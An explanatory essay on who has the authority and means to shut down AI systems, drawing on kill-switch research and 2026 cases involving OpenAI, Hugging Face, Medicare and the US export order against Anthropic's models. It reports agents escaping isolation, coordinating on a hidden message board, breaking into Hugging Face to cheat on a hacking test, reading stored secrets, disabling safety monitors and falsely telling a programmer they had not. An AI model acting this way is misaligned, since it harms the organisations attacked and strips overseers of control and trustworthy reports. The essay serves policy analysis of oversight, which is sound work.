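# Who decides to unplug an AI system: authority, agreement and the question of "we"

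## The question "who is 'we'?" and what it takes to stop an AI system

A common answer to warnings about dangerous AI is that "we" could always unplug the computers it runs on. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Oliver Sourbut (2023) describes a meeting at which officials of the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" The reply dealt mostly with the mechanics of stopping things, but the written version also contains a counterquestion that Sourbut concedes is barely developed: "who is 'we' and how do we agree to unplug something?"

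Sourbut lists six properties, any one of which can make a system hard to unplug if the system has enough of it. The system may gain power too fast for anyone to react (rapidity) or without anyone noticing (imperceptibility). It may have no single point of failure (robustness), and people may rely on it (dependence). It may be able to deter or strike back at those who try to unplug it (defence), and it may copy itself or grow (expansionism).

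Dependence is the property that raises the question "who is 'we'?", because it divides people's interests. Closing a large bank or a power station harms particular people, so those people have a reason to prevent it. The same is true of an AI system that some people rely on for their lives or work and others fear. Sourbut compares this to climate change, where agreement about energy is hard to reach even though the danger is relatively clear, and expects the uncertainty about AI to make agreement even harder. Sourbut also predicts that emotional attachment will produce perhaps as much resistance as economic need. OpenAI met roughly this kind of resistance when it retired its GPT-4o model.

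### What runs where

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists of weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The company that trained it, called the developer, loads copies of the weights onto specialized processors in data centers. These data centers often belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers. The user's phone sends a question over the internet and displays the answer. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that turning off the phone does not stop the model, which is in a corporate data center and earns the company money.

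Another organization, the deployer, is frequently involved between the developer and the user. It runs a model for its own purposes, often under license from the developer. A bank that uses a model for customer service is a deployer. So is a company that runs an agent, an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction.

An AI agent splits the system further, into a model and a program that carries out the model's requests. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) stresses that the model only produces output. When asked to send an email, it outputs a request to send one, and nothing happens until the program, which is conventional software and holds the password to the mail account, acts on that request. The model and the program usually run on different firms' servers. The program may still carry out instructions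 it has already received after the developer stops the model, and the model keeps serving everyone else if the deployer stops the program.

So there are several plugs, and they belong to different people.

### Who can stop it, and at which level

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the ways to stop an AI system by level, from the physical equipment up to the software and communications through which the system acts. Every level can have a kill switch, which is any mechanism that someone has prepared in advance for a fast shutdown. Every level also has at least one *intervention owner*, a party with technical control over the means of shutdown at that level. The intervention owner need not be the developer or own the AI system.

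At each level the stop can be narrow or broad. An infrastructure owner, for instance, can disconnect one chip or an entire data center. Perez maps six sites at which someone can halt a running agent, with the party that typically controls each:

| Site | Usual intervention owner | A narrow stop and a broad one | What the stop leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Refuse one account; refuse everyone | Instructions already issued |
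| The agent's access to tools and services | Deployer | Cancel one password; cancel all of them | A program that may retry or find another route |
| The servers running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud provider | One server; all the deployer's servers | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Developer | One group of machines; all of them | Programs with actions under way |
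| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | One buyer; a whole class of chips | Chips already in use, since export controls govern only their acquisition |
| The electricity | Utility or data center | One chip; a whole data center | Effects outside the building, and possibly damaged logs |

Feldgoise and colleagues add the network as another place to stop an agent, where an operator can block a single address or cut the connections among many. None of these stops undoes what an agent has already done, such as sending messages or making payments.

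A switch in the processors could work in reverse, stopping the system unless someone keeps authorizing it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only while they hold a valid "operating license". Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described a similar design to Hall (2026) for *What even is an AI kill switch?*. The system would run only if it received a message from the authorities every minute. The people who want the system to continue would have to keep agreeing, whereas an ordinary switch requires the people who want a stop to agree and act. This would shift a lot of power to whoever issues the license, and Perez notes that the scheme can be no better than that party's judgment and evidence. It would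 also need international agreement, since the think tank says that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all of them.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." He called a global cutoff almost impossible. Both judgments can be right because they concern different incidents. When a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer can close the account or block the address. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment without its deployer's knowledge may require several broad interventions at once, by owners who have never dealt with each other. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) calls the last resort, a power cut, "at best a weak backstop."

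An order to shut something down thus has to carry a good deal of information. Feldgoise and colleagues put it as a series of questions:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will halt it?
- Who owns that intervention, and how can anyone reach them?
- How will anyone verify that it worked?

Finding an AI system's owner can use up the time available to stop it. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI estimates that a developer that notices a serious problem in another company's system could take hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them.

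Persuasion matters because the owners may be free to refuse. Perez cites a precedent from ordinary computer security, the Conficker worm, a self-spreading malicious program that appeared in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the registries that administer web addresses worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit."

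### Five jobs in one word

When people say "we can switch it off", they have in mind something like the red button beside an escalator. Any rider can see the danger and press the button without permission. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez uses the case to show that having a working button in plain sight does not ensure that anyone will decide to press it. An unnecessary emergency stop can also injure riders. The corresponding errors for AI are failing to shut down a system that was too dangerous to run (a missed alarm) and shutting down one that was safe enough (a false alarm).

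One person could have stopped the escalator alone, but the "we" who would stop an AI system must do at least five things: notice that something is wrong, decide that it warrants a stop, have the authority to order one, carry it out, and keep the system off afterwards.

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain uses an agent to order its medicines. A wholesaler notices that the agent has begun ordering a hundred times the usual quantity of insulin, and calls the chain. The chain's managers decide that the agent must stop, but under their contract only the software company that supplies and runs it may order a shutdown. The software company gives the order, and the cloud provider whose servers it rents switches them off. An automatic backup then starts the agent in another data center, and it stays off only when the model's developer refuses all further requests from that account. Stopping the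 agent took five parties, any of which could have failed or refused to do its part.

Real systems divide the jobs in much this way. Perez observes that banks, hospitals and airlines often meet an AI failure before the model's provider does, but they cannot inspect the model and so depend on the provider's account of what went wrong. Other industries have dealt with this split deliberately. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. In almost all of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, the knowledge used to decide whether to stop a system comes from the regulated firm. None of them settles who may authorize a system's return to service, or on what evidence, so the fifth job is assigned to no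 one.

Deciding to stop a system is also difficult because the party best able to do it is often the one that profits from the system. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a company that shuts down its system bears the competitive and operational costs. It may also have to decide before the facts are known. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, argues in the same article that a kill switch will not help companies unless they have set policies in advance for how to respond.

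Colgan and colleagues object that current US proposals address who should decide to stop an AI system but neglect how anyone would do it. The objection is fair, but the two problems are hard to separate, because a decision-maker who does not own the off switch needs the cooperation of someone who does.

### Control, authority and legitimacy

*Practical control* is the ability to carry out a shutdown, with or without the right to order it. *Authority* is the right to order a shutdown under law, contract or company rules. In the pharmacy case, the cloud provider had practical control over its servers all along, and the software company had authority over the agent.

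People can control an AI system without having any authority over it. Perez reports a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's and told the agent to shut down. It did, and on his instructions it also deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. A system that obeys anyone who seems to have authority can be hijacked as easily as it can be stopped, so a shutdown mechanism has to check who is giving the order.

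To see whether authority or means is usually missing, Perez took some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and had two language models from different laboratories classify them independently. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the obstacle varied with the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, somebody usually had some means of intervening but nobody had clear authority to use it. For vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or autonomously, the means were mostly lacking. A stop that comes early enough may leave no harm to report, so the 80 percent is not a failure rate for shutdowns in general. The split between the two obstacles is more informative. It suggests that new legal powers would help most with the first group and would do little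 for the second until someone builds a way to stop those systems.

A decision has *legitimacy* if the people it affects have good reason to accept it beyond its being lawful. Suppose the software company stops the ordering agent as its contract allows, and forty pharmacies run out of heart medicine. Patients could accept that the company was within its rights and still object that nobody had considered their interests or told them the reasons. This is Sourbut's problem of dependence in a legal setting. The more people rely on a system, the less a contract alone can justify one party switching it off for all of them.

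### Shutdown and pause

Public debate often confuses shutdowns with pauses. A *shutdown* stops a running AI system by withdrawing access to it, halting its computation, or cutting its network or power. A *pause* stops or delays the training or release of new systems, while existing ones keep running. An agent that is emptying a bank account needs to be shut down, because a pause would leave it running. Someone who fears what the next generation of models will be able to do wants a pause, since being able to shut down current models would help little.

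The leading developers' written commitments are almost entirely about pausing. OpenAI promises in its safety framework to halt further development of a model that reaches the highest risk threshold until suitable safeguards have been specified. Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model from release, and Anthropic's commits the company to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances. According to Perez, none of the three provides for halting a model that is already running. A developer that controls the servers can still halt one, and Anthropic withdrew two models from all their users in June 2026 because of a government order under an export law.

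## OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face, July 2026: who noticed and who stopped them

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the isolation that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had trained the models and was running both the agents and the tests, so it had the ability and the authority to stop the agents. It began stopping them six days after the intrusion had ended.

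The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, and on a research model that it never meant to release. The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 700 agents took part in the attack, citing a review by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research.

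The timeline below draws on three sources. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone had identified the attacker.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | Who could act, and what they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet against OpenAI's restrictions | One team inside OpenAI | OpenAI could end the runs; the activity continues into June |
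| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity | OpenAI's security responders | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken over an internal software service | The responders and their leaders | They take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | The hacking tests resume | OpenAI | OpenAI restarts them |
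| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and, from July 11, break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, through its own alerts | OpenAI could halt the agents but is unaware of the attack; Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, though nobody outside can say whose agents they were | Hugging Face has reported it to law enforcement; OpenAI's tests go on |
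| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion touched OpenAI's data | Neither company sees the connection | OpenAI could still halt the tests; it does not |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI's responders, who do not yet link them to Hugging Face | The responders begin stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI discloses its role | Both companies, then the public | OpenAI prevents anyone from starting the test again |
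| July 23–29 | OpenAI traces the remaining copies of the research model | OpenAI | It shuts them down |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public | OpenAI promises to clarify who may stop and restart such work |

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents going online where they were not supposed to.

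On June 27 the security responders found the message board too. They traced the monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal software service to leave each other notes and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. This was a missed alarm, though perhaps an understandable one, since models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software and some signs of hacking are expected.

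By then at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board. But when a more serious incident began on July 5, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication implied. They treated the incident as a security breach. Their staff removed the agents' access, closed the flaws they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board.

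The tests resumed on July 7. Six minutes after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. Perez found no law or company policy that assigns this decision to anyone. In this case, it may have mattered more than the decision to stop. Halting the run on June 27 would probably have achieved little if OpenAI had restarted it two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing.

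### Two accounts of the discovery

Hugging Face detected the intruders while they were still on its servers. Its AI-based security tools identified the attack by combining several weak signals, but nobody had configured the alert as critical, so the system did not page the on-call team immediately. Hugging Face later said it lost valuable time as a result, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the attack ended two days after it was detected. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last recorded action to 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut network access.

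Hugging Face still did not know whom to contact when it disclosed the attack on July 16. It could not say whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The difference matters for a shutdown because the developer of an open-weight model has no account to close and no access to the copies other people run. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

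Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when the attacker turned out to be a company that had meant no harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure. It also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally." That sentence directly follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so a reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI had spotted the attack too.

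The technical report supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI detected later misbehavior on its own network. The July 19 alert concerned suspicious activity on OpenAI's research systems, and nothing connected it to Hugging Face at the time. It came six days after Hugging Face had ended the break-in and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

The connection emerged on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence that identified the attacker.

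The two companies may have missed a chance three days earlier to connect OpenAI's agents to the intrusion. According to the technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer worried about its data. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, drawing on Reuters, gives a different date. Four people, including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, said the companies first communicated on July 20, after Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. Both dates could be right if Wolf and the others were not counting a routine customer inquiry.

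The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), covered July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, so it leaves out the June 27 decision to let the test run and the July 19 decision to stop it. The evidence on both decisions comes from OpenAI, which says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

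### From the alert to the stop

The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI's responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model and used material that the earlier agents had left behind.

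OpenAI says its "incident responders" stopped the agents, but not whether the responders acted on their own authority or had to ask someone. Executives received regular reports once the company understood the scale of the problem. In August, OpenAI announced reforms that include a plan to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents: who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems, notify the people affected and approve a return to service. Presumably, the company had not made these rights clear before.

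OpenAI owned all of these copies of the models and wanted them off, but stopping them took several actions. On July 20 it blocked the test from running anywhere in the company. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself and of those derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more saved version that had seen little use.

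OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol differently, ending the tests that used the model but leaving the public product running. The company also delayed some training of its frontier models.

### Blocking an agent and halting it

Hugging Face *blocked* the agents from its own systems, while OpenAI *halted* them by ending the runs, so they could no longer act anywhere.

Hugging Face struggled to block the agents. When it closed one route, they tried another, and when one of their temporary workspaces disappeared, they rebuilt their tools in the next. The security team eventually had to shut down a service that Hugging Face's users relied on. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports for SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

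Hugging Face also depended on other AI companies for its defense. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the team first tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to analyze the attack, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run itself. Some shutdowns are impossible because no developer can recall such a model, but in this case its availability helped the victim.

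Blocking protected only Hugging Face. OpenAI's tests kept running after July 13, and agents spent the following days attacking OpenAI's own internal networks. No change to Hugging Face's servers could have prevented those attacks or stopped the agents from moving on to another company.

A victim can block an agent, but only the agent's operator, or the companies that supply the operator's servers or electricity, can halt it. The victim therefore needs to know who the operator is and get its cooperation. Hugging Face did not know who the operator was for a week after cutting the agents off. Once it knew, OpenAI cooperated almost immediately because it had strong reasons to help, whereas a criminal operator would have had none.

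Lee's post-mortem recommends giving every agent a named human owner and authorizing people in advance to shut it down in an emergency. That could have shortened the five and a half hours on July 19. It would have helped less during the six days before, when the people at OpenAI who could have used such authority did not know they had a reason to.

### Victims who had to be told

Hugging Face at least knew that someone had broken in. The agents had also used an application that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, had left open to the internet as their base for the attack, although Modal's own platform remained secure. In an update to its statement on July 28, OpenAI said that its models had entered four accounts on four other services with login details already exposed online. It had found these cases in its own review and said it would notify the services' owners. Fortune (2026) reported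 that OpenAI did not name the services.

The Australian government waited much longer to hear about an earlier breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data, some of it non-public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It told the Australians on September 10, almost three months after the breach, by emailing an inbox where the public can report security flaws.

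The agency that runs the portal opened the email about 36 hours later. News of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The Australian government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI was responsible for most of it, including the four weeks between recording the breach and sending the email.

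The breach did little direct harm. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", and the government found no access to personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese dated the breach to July 18, but the tabled documents date it a month earlier. The government closed the portal and opened an inquiry, which will also examine why Australia's security agencies didn't notice the breach.

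Neither side could have stopped the agent, because neither had noticed it. A duty to notify could have brought the email sooner, but it would not have led to a shutdown in June. Governments have since begun to seek their own powers. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027, members of the US Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns two days after OpenAI's July disclosure, and the European Commission reportedly plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

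### Agents that switched off the alarm

OpenAI stopped the agents on July 19 after an automatic alert, and it later promised to invest heavily in monitoring. On October 20 it disclosed that two of its agents had weakened such monitoring during internal coding work.

On October 3 an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the company's chat application. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

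Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rank these incidents among its most severe. The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade oversight. Either way, the people who must decide on a shutdown may never receive the alert, and a programmer who asks the agent whether its monitor is still running may get a false answer.

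## The US government takes two Anthropic models offline, June 2026

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. By ten that evening, nobody could use them. The government wanted the models stopped but did not run them, so it had to make Anthropic act, and the only law it could readily use was one about exports. In the July case, OpenAI had the power to stop its own agents but did not know that it needed to.

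Anthropic had launched the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Because the model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defending important systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had automated filters meant to stop users from using the model's hacking skills. Officials feared that a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, would give the public Mythos 5's abilities.

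### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon researchers testing Fable found what they took to be such a jailbreak, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a call about something else (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

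Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The models stayed up past the deadline. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatening criminal and civil penalties, and complied.

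Lutnick's order applied only to foreign nationals, but it covered them everywhere, including those who lived in the United States and worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by disabling both models for everyone. It left its other models running.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 US companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable's users regained access on July 1, after nearly three weeks without it.

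The decision to restore access was Lutnick's, though he had published no criteria for it. In the June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time". When he lifted the controls, he cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for its models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

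### Export control as a shutdown power

Suppose a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa types a question into Fable, which runs on servers in the United States. For Lutnick's order to be lawful, the reply has to count as an export to Canada.

The legal argument begins with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exporting technology with both civilian and military uses. The department usually extends such controls by publishing a rule and inviting comments. It can act faster by notifying a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a license for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly, and without publishing them, to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment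 to China.

Lutnick cited two grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The government had never used either one to require a license for every foreigner worldwide.

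The *deemed-export rule* covers the engineer in Seattle. It treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. If a chip company gives the Canadian engineer its secret designs, the law treats this as an export to Canada, even if the papers never leave the building.

Answering the engineer's question probably doesn't release any technology. Fable's users send and receive text, and never see the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

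The government's best reply may rest on *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If access lets a rival reproduce much of a model, giving access may amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. It would be odd to treat the equally laborious copying of a model differently.

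Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government's legal position. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) he calls the framework at least plausible on its face, but argues that much depends on what the department was controlling. A control on the weights would fit the law best, but it would not affect ordinary users and might lock out the foreign researchers at Anthropic whom the company needed to fix the problem. A control on dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also be lawful, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. To justify a ban on all foreign access on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

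The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, named the two models but no particular outputs. That left the government with the weakest version of its case. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". In a June 18 letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies.

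In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, reviews the alternatives to export law and finds no US law that would clearly and immediately have let the government shut the models down for everyone. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared emergency and a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly a means of directing production. No agency can recall AI software the way regulators can recall a drug. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, so Christakis concludes that they singled out foreigners because export law does.

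The government therefore had authority, at most, over foreigners' access. Americans lost the models because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, including criminals.

Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

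### What Amazon's researchers had found

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI lead, gave the government's account in a post on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

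Anthropic described the same finding differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

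These accounts agree that the government asked for a withdrawal and that Anthropic declined because it considered the finding minor, but they differ on whether it was minor.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied much of its computing power and belonged to Project Glasswing. It is hard to see what Amazon stood to gain from the shutdown. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other laboratories. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security.

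After the shutdown, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

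Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but it has some outside support. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later regarded the document as misleading. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that, according to people close to the matter, agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable days before its launch. The shutdown looks like a false alarm, at least as a response to Amazon's report.

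The tests show that this bypass gave attackers nothing new, but a filter that lets through one request it should have blocked may let through a worse one. Anthropic responds that it deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests as well, so a jailbreak can get into this "safety margin" without coming near the dangerous abilities. It says that none of the jailbreaks reported so far went much further. This answer is reasonable, but officials could not easily check it on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic also says that someone will probably eventually find a *universal* jailbreak, which unlocks a whole range of harmful abilities.

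Officials may have had other reasons to distrust the company. The government had approved 111 organizations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

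Others suspected that the export order was meant to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. Because Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

### The repair

To get its models back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but doesn't say how many more. Users had already been complaining that Fable's safeguards were too broad, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* expects the change to make the model even harder to use for defending systems.

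When the filter blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. So the repair probably did little to keep those vulnerabilities from an attacker, even if it helped end the dispute.

### People who had no say

A handful of senior officials made the decision after hearing from Amazon, several other companies and Anthropic's executives. They did not consult most of the people it affected:

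- *Fable's users.* Anthropic had made the model available to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it.
- *Allied governments.* Washington gave them no notice. The European Commission, which had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, had to work out afterwards what the order meant for Europeans.
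- *Security defenders.* Organizations that had Mythos 5 to find holes in their own systems lost it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that this was exactly when allies were supposed to be using it for cyberdefense.
- *Anthropic's foreign employees*, who could not use their own company's models for two weeks.
- *Congress.* The four House members wrote to Lutnick six days after the order. Among their twelve questions was who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

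French politicians concluded that their country was too dependent on American technology. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Christakis thinks it is wrong to call the episode a kill switch aimed at Europe, since Americans lost the models too. He is probably right about the motive, but a British hospital still lost Fable.

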